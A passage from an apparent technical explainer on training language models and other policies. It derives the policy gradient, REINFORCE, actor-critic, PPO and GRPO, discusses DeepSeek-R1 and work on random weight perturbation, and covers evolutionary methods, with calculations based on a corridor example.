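No number of failed attempts can prove that a base model lacked an ability. With $p = 0.001$, all 256 attempts at a problem fail about 77% of the time, and a softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the number of attempts the user can make matters more. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL, a model with unusually long reinforcement learning training, with its base model. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL answered 96% correctly in one attempt, against 12% for the base model. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, and the base model's wider range is useful only to someone who can make many attempts and reliably pick out the correct answer.

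### Random changes to pretrained weights

If pretraining supplies most of the ability, even a crude search near the pretrained weights might find a better policy. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random Gaussian noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and measured how often this helped. They define the solution density as the probability that a random change $\epsilon$ raises the score $s$ by at least $m$:

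$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\right]$$

The density of improved models rose with size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most improved models were specialists, which gained on one task and lost on others. Gan and Isola call a dense neighbourhood of improved models a thicket.

Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, creates up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, tests each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, which improve the parameters over many rounds. The comparison favours RandOpt because it used 50 answers per question while PPO and GRPO used one. The other methods also improved considerably when Gan and Isola added voting. Part of RandOpt's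 gain was superficial. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 points from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing the weights. Each of their variants changes the policy by adding its own fixed list of random numbers to the model's logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The selection and voting work as before. With 1,000 variants, this method raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random changes to the weights reached 74.7% with 1,000 variants and 80.7% with 5,000. When both methods used 5,000 variants, they were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on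 three.

Voting explains much of this. When Dufour and colleagues sampled answers from the original model and took a majority vote, with no selection, they reached 77.7% on MATH-500. Selection made more difference for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were often too poor for a vote to help. These results weaken the argument that RandOpt's success shows there is a thicket of experts in the space of weights. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not rule out such a thicket, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters.

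Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked for such experts in 18 models. For each model they made 300 random changes to the weights at several noise levels and tested the best 20 on new examples. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had at least one real improvement, but on average only a fifth of the selected 20 were still better on the new examples. On nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language, the search succeeded mainly where a wide range of internal changes produced the behaviour. Improved models therefore exist near the pretrained weights, but how common they are depends heavily on the model and the task.

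The same study gives more direct evidence that small changes can be enough. Gröger and colleagues trained a single list of numbers per layer and added it to the network's internal values in the same way for every input. This raised average accuracy across 17 tasks from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method with roughly a hundred times as many trainable parameters, reached 74.5%. The training was supervised, using labelled examples, so the results show what the pretrained network already contained but not how reinforcement learning uses it.

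Such methods find little without pretraining. When Gan and Isola ran RandOpt on networks with random weights, accuracy stayed near zero at every network size. Gröger and colleagues tested saved copies of one model from different stages of pretraining. After 9 billion tokens of text, their small addition raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model needed 105 billion tokens before it did better than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

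## Training by gradient descent

The gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the list of slopes of the expected return, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. Gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

The step size $\alpha$, also called the learning rate, strongly affects the result of training. In the corridor, where $J(\theta) = -6 - 2e^{\theta} - 4e^{-\theta}$, the slope at $\theta = 0$ is $-2 + 4 = +2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first step takes $\theta$ to 0.2 and the second to about 0.28, where the expected return is −11.67, close to the maximum of −11.66. With $\alpha = 1$, the first step overshoots to $\theta = 2$, where the slope is about −14. The second step takes $\theta$ to about −12, where the agent chooses "left" so often that it needs about 825,000 steps on average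 to get out.

Most machine-learning software minimises a loss, so it can maximise the return $J$ if the loss is set to $-J$. The gradient of $-J$ is $-\nabla J$, so gradient descent on $-J$ changes $\theta$ in the same way as gradient ascent on $J$.

For most tasks nobody has a formula for $J$, so the program has to estimate the gradient from episodes.

### The policy gradient

The expected return is a sum over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability:

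$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)$$

The return $R(\tau)$ of a given trajectory is a fixed number. Changing $\theta$ changes only how likely the trajectory is, so

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)$$

Running the policy doesn't give an estimate of this sum directly, because $\nabla P$ is not a probability and the sum is not an average over episodes. The rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla \ln P = \nabla P / P$, solves the problem. It lets us replace $\nabla P$ with $P\, \nabla \ln P$:

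$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln P(\tau \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla \ln P(\tau \mid \theta)\right]$$

This is an average over the policy's own episodes, which a program can estimate by running some. It still contains the probability of the whole trajectory, including the physics. But that probability is a product, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

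$$\ln P(\tau \mid \theta) = \ln \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The starting state and the physics don't depend on $\theta$, so their slopes are zero. Only the policy's terms remain:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta)\right]$$

This is why the method needs no model of the environment. The physics still affects which episodes occur, but running the episodes captures that effect. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable either. It can come from a program that checks an answer or from a person who presses a button, since the formula uses only the resulting number.

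The slope $\nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta)$ gives the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the chosen action more likely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) derives that, for a policy with two actions and one parameter, the slope is $1 - p$ for the action with probability $p$ and $-p$ for the other. In the corridor at $\theta = 0$, the slope is therefore +0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left".

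### REINFORCE

The formula above multiplies every action's slope by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. An action cannot affect the past, and we can drop those earlier rewards because of a useful fact about the slopes. For any observation, their average over the policy's own choices is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid o; \theta)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid o; \theta) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid o; \theta) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

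The action probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. It follows that the gradient of the log-probability of $a_t$ is zero on average over the actions the agent might draw. A reward from before step $t$ is already fixed when the agent draws $a_t$, so multiplying it by this gradient adds noise but contributes nothing on average. Dropping these earlier rewards leaves the *return-to-go*, $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onwards.

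Ronald Williams published the resulting algorithm in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. In its basic form it works as follows.

1. Run the current policy for one episode and record every observation, action and reward.
2. For each step $t$, add up the rewards from that step to the end to get $G_t$.
3. For each step, change the parameters by $\alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta)$, where $b$ is a reference level called the *baseline*, which may be zero.
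4. Repeat with the new parameters.

Richard Sutton and three colleagues gave the gradient another form in 2000, known as the policy gradient theorem. If $n(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in an episode, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there and then following the current policy, then

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s n(s) \sum_a Q(s,a)\, \nabla \pi(a \mid s; \theta)$$

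The theorem shows that the gradient needs no term for the slope of $n(s)$, even though a change in $\theta$ also changes which states the agent visits. We can test this on the corridor at $\theta = 0$, where we can calculate everything. The slope of the probability of "right" is $p(1-p) = 0.25$, and that of "left" is −0.25.

| Square | Expected visits | $Q$ for "right" | $Q$ for "left" | Contribution to the gradient |
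|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −11 | −13 | 6 × 0.25 × 2 = +3 |
| Middle | 4 | −13 | −7 | 4 × 0.25 × (−6) = −6 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | −11 | 2 × 0.25 × 10 = +5 |

The total is +2, which matches the slope of $J$. The middle square pulls the other way because "left" is the correct move there.

### When the best episode gives the wrong update

The quickest way out of the corridor is right, left, right. Its returns-to-go are −3, −2 and −1, and at $\theta = 0$ its slopes are +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. With no baseline, the total update, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is

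$$(-3)(0.5) + (-2)(-0.5) + (-1)(0.5) = -1.0$$

This lowers $\theta$, making "right" less likely, although the true gradient is +2 and the episode was the best possible. Every return in this task is negative, so REINFORCE makes every action the agent takes less likely, by different amounts. In this episode it did so twice for "right" and only once for "left".

A baseline changes the question from whether the return was positive to whether it was better than usual. At $\theta = 0$ the expected return from the start is −12. With that as the baseline, the weights on the three slopes become 9, 10 and 11:

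$$(9)(0.5) + (10)(-0.5) + (11)(0.5) = +5.0$$

Now the good episode makes "right" more likely.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the estimate, and the proof uses the same fact about the slopes. Suppose the baseline $b(o)$ depends on the observation but not on the action. Its average effect on the update at that observation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[b(o)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid o; \theta)\right] = b(o) \sum_a \pi(a \mid o; \theta)\, \nabla \ln \pi(a \mid o; \theta) = b(o) \cdot 0 = 0$$

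So any baseline of this kind, even a badly chosen one, gives the same gradient on average. In the corridor, REINFORCE's updates average +2 over many episodes with or without the −12. The baseline changes how much the individual updates scatter around that average.

### Credit assignment and variance

A long episode may contain one very good action and a hundred that made little difference. Working out which actions led to the rewards is the *credit assignment* problem. REINFORCE uses only each action's return-to-go, the sum of the rewards that follow it, and solves the problem by averaging over many episodes. Good actions come before high returns more often than bad ones do, and the effects of the other actions cancel out. This method has high variance because each return-to-go also depends on chance events later in the episode.

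For the corridor, the same kind of equations that gave $J(p)$ also give the exact spread of each estimate at $\theta = 0$. The last column of the table below shows how many episodes a program must average to reduce the standard error to 1, which is half the size of the true gradient.

| What multiplies each slope | Average update | Standard deviation | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the whole episode | +2 | 44.3 | 1,959 |
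| Return-to-go | +2 | 27.1 | 733 |
| Return-to-go with a baseline of −12 | +2 | 16.6 | 277 |
| Exact advantage of each move | +2 | 1.7 | 3 |

Dropping past rewards and adding a baseline cuts the number of episodes to about a seventh. Even so, a single episode's update has a standard deviation eight times its average, so the update often points the wrong way. The result in the last row requires more knowledge, which actor-critic methods try to learn.

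### Actor-critic methods

The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average return in that situation. An actor-critic method estimates the advantage with a second function, the *critic*, which predicts the return from each situation. The policy is the *actor*. Training adjusts the critic by regression, moving each prediction towards the return that followed.

If $V$ is the critic's prediction, the simplest estimate of the advantage is

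$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$$

The temporal-difference error is the reward just received, plus the predicted return from the new situation, minus the predicted return from the old one. It measures how much better or worse one step turned out than predicted.

Suppose the simulator shows the critic which square the agent is in, while the policy still sees nothing. A designer can do this because only training uses the critic. At $\theta = 0$ the correct predictions for the three squares are −12, −10 and −6. In the episode right, left, right, the estimates are +1, +3 and +5. All three moves were correct, and each gets its own positive estimate. The program can separate the effect of a move from the luck that followed without needing later episodes, and three episodes now achieve what took 277 before.

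In practice, though, the critic's predictions start out wrong. If they are all zero, every step in the corridor gets $\delta_t = -1$ whatever the agent did, so the average update is zero and the policy can't improve until the critic has learned something. An inaccurate critic does less harm as a baseline subtracted from actual returns, because it then adds noise but no bias.

Most implementations choose a point between these extremes. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use, adds up the one-step estimates with shrinking weights:

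$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just $\delta_t$ and relies heavily on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the estimate is the sum of the $\delta$ values from step $t$ onward. The intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return-to-go minus $V(o_t)$. In the corridor episode, the $\delta$ values 1, 3 and 5 add up to 9, which equals the return-to-go of −3 minus the critic's prediction of −12.

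### PPO

The policy gradient formula holds only for episodes from the current policy, so strictly speaking, the program should discard its episodes after each update and collect new ones. This is wasteful when episodes are hard to collect. Taking more steps on the same data is risky, because a large change to the policy can ruin it, as the step to $\theta = 2$ did in the corridor. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps often led to destructively large updates.

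Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), reuses each batch of data for several rounds of updates but removes the incentive for large changes. It compares the new probability of each recorded action with the old one:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta)}{\pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta_{\text{old}})}$$

PPO then maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}\left(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)$$

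where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of it. Before the first update on each new batch, the ratio is 1 and the slope of this objective is the ordinary policy gradient.

When $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action's old probability is 0.5, a positive advantage means that raising the probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.6. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the sample contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective becomes flat once the probability falls to 0.4. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. For example, if the probability of a bad action has risen to 0.7, clipping alone would leave no gradient to correct it. The unclipped term is lower, so the minimum selects it and the gradient still pushes the probability down.

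Clipping does not strictly keep the ratio inside the interval, because all actions share the same parameters and an update for one sample can push another sample's ratio outside it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, which is a bound on how far the policy may move in one update. TRPO enforces this bound with calculations that take more compute.

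Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds for each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task, HalfCheetah. The best version that replaced clipping with a penalty for moving away from the old policy averaged 0.74. Results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO had the highest average score over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, on 30 games. Over the last 100 episodes, however, a rival method, ACER, scored highest on 28 games and PPO on 19.

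A full PPO program usually trains the critic at the same time and may add an entropy bonus.

### GRPO

For a language model, the critic is a serious expense. It is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it has to predict from a half-finished answer whether the final answer will be right. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without a critic. The program samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

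$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces the number of models in memory from three to two, the policy and a reference copy.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

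GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of the same model. For whole answers, with $\rho_i$ as the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, the objective is the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

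$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* writes the ratio separately for each token and averages over the tokens in an answer. As a side effect, each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets only a tenth of the weight it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000.

The group average is not strictly a baseline in the sense of the proof above, because it includes the reward of the answer being compared with it. This is harmless, since it multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, a reduction of one sixteenth for a group of 16, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the direction, because it changes how much each question counts. A question that the model answers correctly once in 16 tries gets about twice the weight of one that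 it gets right half the time. So GRPO does not follow the exact gradient of average reward, though it still favours the better answers to each question.

In the first test, reinforcement learning with 64 answers per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on the GSM8K school maths problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

### Policy gradients on language models

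In 2025 and 2026, researchers used GRPO on many kinds of task with little change to the algorithm. *DeepDiver* (2025) applies it to a model that searches the web, and *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) to a language model that plays Go. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains models to use tools while solving maths problems and leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The source of the reward varies most. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest reward, the 1 or 0 of RLVR.

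DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case with published details. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a first version, R1-Zero, from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 Base, using GRPO alone and no examples of worked solutions. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer (the RLVR reward) and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers, and it did not score the reasoning itself.

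Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where it did this.

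The update rule offers a simple explanation of how this can happen without any reward for checking. GRPO gives every token in a correct answer the same push, whether or not the token helped. If answers that include a check are correct more often than other answers to the same question, then over thousands of questions the tokens that begin a check get more pushes up than down. Credit is assigned by averaging over many answers, as in the corridor.

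Some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, after about 8,200 updates, both accuracy and answer length jumped. The starting accuracy of 15.6% also mattered, because if the model had never answered a question correctly, every advantage would have been zero and it would have had nothing to learn from.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more supervised training. They added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which made the answers more readable but slightly lowered performance. For open-ended requests that no program can check, they used reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. The final model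 was only slightly more accurate on the mathematics examination, at 79.8%. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well answers suit users, rose from 24.7 to 87.6, though the supervised training contributed to this too.

In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ was 10 instead of PPO's usual 0.2. A ratio of probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the lower limit of −9 had no effect, and the upper limit applied only after a probability had grown elevenfold. Guo and colleagues found that a lower value cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable.

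A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares PPO and GRPO on the MATH benchmark with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, but came close with $\lambda = 1$. A likely reason is that the answers are long. At 0.95, the weight on a one-step estimate 100 tokens later is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, so the final reward has little effect on the early tokens except through the critic's predictions. GRPO's main advantage here was that it needed neither a critic network nor tuning of $\lambda$.

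### What researchers have proved about convergence

In general, $J(\theta)$ can have many peaks, and policy gradient methods can get stuck on a low one because they follow the local slope. Santana gives the standard guarantee that REINFORCE converges to a local optimum if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. In the corridor, that is also the global optimum, because $J(\theta)$ curves downwards everywhere and has only one peak.

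Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade, Jason Lee and Gaurav Mahajan proved a stronger result in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) for a softmax policy with a separate logit for every action in every state, using exact gradients instead of estimates. If episodes can start in any state and the steps are small enough, gradient ascent converges to the best policy, even though $J$ is not concave. Their theorem for this basic method doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

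*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Jincheng Mei and three colleagues, 2020) proved that, under similar conditions, the gap to the best possible return shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates. A task with one decision shows where this rate comes from. If the correct action earns 1 and the other earns 0, then $J = p$ and the slope is $p(1-p)$, which almost vanishes when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. With a step size of 1, going from $p = 0.5$ to $p = 0.999$ takes about 1,000 updates, and reaching 0.9999 takes about 10,000. The paper also proved that an entropy bonus makes convergence much faster, but the policy then converges to the optimum of the altered objective.

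The same flatness also slows learning when the correct action is unlikely. A policy that starts at $p = 0.001$ needs about 1,000 updates to reach 0.5, even with perfect gradients. The factor in front of $1/t$ depends on how unlikely the correct actions become during training, and it can be very large. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Gen Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some environments the number of updates grows at least exponentially with the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. This holds even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. Until the agent has learned to act well in later states, the correct actions in earlier states look bad, and training makes them rare. Their probabilities then take many updates to recover, and the delays compound from state to state.

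These environments are worst cases, so they don't show that typical tasks behave this way. The *natural* policy gradient avoids the problem by rescaling each step according to how much it changes the action probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues showed that it reaches a near-optimal policy in a number of updates that doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. TRPO and PPO are practical relatives of this method. But none of the guarantees of reaching the best policy covers a large neural network that learns from noisy samples, receives only part of the state and shares its parameters across every situation. The evidence that policy gradients work for language models therefore comes from experiments.

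### Where the reward enters

All the methods in this family change the parameters by some version of

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \hat{A}_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid o_t; \theta)$$

The reward enters the update only through $\hat{A}_t$, a number that multiplies the gradient $\nabla \ln \pi$. The gradient itself depends on the observation, the action and the current parameters. *DeepSeekMath* uses this to put supervised and reinforcement learning in a single formula. In supervised training the answers are given and the multiplier is 1 for every token, while in reinforcement learning the model produces the answers and the multiplier depends on the reward. A correct answer with an advantage of 1 has the same effect, before any clipping or penalty, as a human-written example with identical wording.

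The policy doesn't receive this multiplier as an input. In GRPO, rewards of 3 for wrong answers and 13 for correct ones would produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, so the trained model would have the same parameters with either pair.

A critic, however, learns to predict returns, and if it shares layers with the policy, as in some PPO programs, its training also shapes the numbers the policy uses to choose actions. A designer can also include rewards in the observation, so that the policy can respond to them as it would to any other input. The general policies in *Reinforcement Learning* receive past rewards this way, and a video game may show the score on the screen. If the observation contains no reward information, the reward affects behaviour only through the changes it has already made to $\theta$. Deleting the reward from the cart-pole simulator after training would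 not change the probabilities the network returns for any observation.

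## Training by evolution

Evolutionary methods train a policy without computing gradients through the network. The simplest one repeats three steps. It copies the parameters $\theta$ and adds a small random number to each (mutation), runs the altered policy to measure its return (scoring), and keeps whichever version had the higher return for the next round (selection).

In the corridor, a mutation from $\theta = 0$ to $\theta = 0.5$ raises the expected return from −12 to −11.72, so the program should keep it. But the program only has sampled returns, and at $\theta = 0$ the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of about 9.6. Comparing one episode from each version is therefore little better than flipping a coin. The program would need about 9,500 episodes of each version to reduce the standard error of the difference to half the improvement. Evolutionary methods differ mainly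 in how they handle this noise and choose the next mutations.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm runs the loop on many policies at once. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan, et al., 2017) used a deliberately simple version to train networks with more than four million parameters to play Atari games. Each generation had 1,000 new networks, and each network played one episode. The 20 with the highest scores became parents. To make a child, the program picked a parent at random and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to its parameters. It also copied the best network unchanged into the next generation. Because a score from one episode is unreliable, it chose that network by testing the top ten for 30 more episodes each. Many genetic algorithms also mix the parameters of two parents, a step called crossover, but this one did not.

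Of the 13 games, the genetic algorithm scored highest on three, the value-based method DQN on three, evolution strategies (explained below) on three, and the actor-critic method A3C on four. Such and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. DQN had trained on a fifth as many frames, and the published A3C scores came from different starting positions.

They also tried plain random search, which draws networks from the starting distribution and keeps the best one. It beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, one random network scored 3,620 after less than an hour of search, while DQN averaged 797 after 7 to 10 days of training. The same network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 new starts, so its high score wasn't a single lucky run. Some of these games were evidently easier than the leading algorithms' scores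 had suggested, so doing well on them is weaker evidence for any training method. Still, the genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, and significantly on nine of them, so repeated selection did help.

The genetic algorithm did much worse than evolution strategies at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. It needed about 1,500 generations to pass a score of 6,000, compared with about 100 for evolution strategies. Such and colleagues could not explain why.

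Their program stored each network as a list of random seeds, one for the starting network and one for each later mutation, which is enough to rebuild the network exactly. The list grows with the number of generations but not with the size of the network, so a network of four million parameters fits into a few thousand bytes. This method is also important in the larger systems below.

### Evolving the structure, or the shape of the mutations

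Genetic algorithms of this kind change the weights but not which units are connected. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves both. For the cart and pole, it could begin with four inputs connected directly to two outputs and no hidden units. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or split a connection by inserting a new unit. In a split, the connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.

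Adding a connection or unit to a network often lowers its score until the new weights have adapted, and ordinary selection would remove the addition too early. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. It also numbers each new connection when it first appears, so that it can line up matching connections when it crosses two networks with different structures. This bookkeeping suits networks that start tiny and grow one unit at a time, but it is less practical for networks with millions of weights.

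Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which keeps the policy's structure fixed and learns which mutations to try. The program draws parameter lists from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by score and moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones. It also stretches the distribution along the directions that led to improvements. If raising one parameter helps only when another falls, later samples will increasingly change the two in opposite directions. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying all rewards by ten has no effect.

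To describe the shape of its search distribution, CMA-ES must store a number for every pair of parameters. The cart-pole network with 4,610 parameters needs about 10.6 million such numbers, and a network with a million parameters would need about 500 billion. This is why CMA-ES has mostly succeeded on problems with fewer parameters.

### The evolution strategies update

Evolution strategies (ES) go back to work by Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in the 1960s and 1970s. The version now common in reinforcement learning comes from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017). It keeps a single list of parameters $\theta$ instead of selecting parents to survive into the next generation. The program tries many random changes to $\theta$ and moves $\theta$ towards the ones that scored well. These changes have the same standard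 deviation $\sigma$ in every direction throughout training, so the program doesn't need to store a covariance matrix.

The method maximises the average return of the policies around $\theta$:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one for each parameter. Write $x = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$ for the changed parameters and $p(x \mid \theta)$ for their probability density, a bell curve centred on $\theta$. Then

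$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, J(x)\, dx$$

As in the derivation of the policy gradient, $\theta$ affects only the probabilities, so the same rule for logarithms gives

$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, J(x)\, \nabla \ln p(x \mid \theta)\, dx$$

For a bell curve, $\ln p(x \mid \theta)$ is $-\|x-\theta\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. So

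$$\nabla J_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

The program estimates this average with $n$ changed copies of the policy. It runs copy $i$ for an episode, records the return $R_i$, and updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\epsilon_i$$

We only had to differentiate the bell curve, whose formula we know. The network, the environment and the reward enter the gradient formula only through $J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)$, and the return of one episode is an unbiased estimate of that value. The program therefore needs only each copy's return, not a record of which actions it took or when the rewards came. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a blog post about the same work, describes ES as REINFORCE in which the agent's action is to pick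 a whole list of parameters at once.

As with REINFORCE, subtracting a constant from every return leaves the average update unchanged, because $\epsilon$ averages zero. Salimans and colleagues achieve a similar effect by testing perturbations in mirrored pairs, $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. If the two returns are $R_+$ and $R_-$, the pair's estimate of the gradient is

$$\frac{R_+ - R_-}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon$$

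and anything that adds equally to both returns cancels out.

### One step in the corridor

Take the corridor at $\theta = 0$ and try perturbations of +0.5 and −0.5. The expected returns are

$$J(0.5) = -6 - 2e^{0.5} - 4e^{-0.5} \approx -11.72$$
$$J(-0.5) = -6 - 2e^{-0.5} - 4e^{0.5} \approx -13.81$$

The difference is 2.08 and the two points are 1 apart, so the estimated slope is about 2.08, while the true slope is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the update moves $\theta$ to about 0.21, and the exact gradient would have moved it to 0.2. The program gets this close without using the formula for the action probabilities.

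The estimate is slightly too high because $J$ is not a straight line between the two points. Smaller perturbations reduce this error, but they also shrink the difference between the two returns, and then the randomness of the episodes hides it. We can calculate both effects exactly for this corridor. The last column shows how many episodes the program needs to bring the standard error down to 1, half the true slope.

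| Perturbation | Average estimated slope | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 2.003 | about 9,260 |
| ±0.5 | 2.08 | about 430 |
| ±1 | 2.35 | about 160 |

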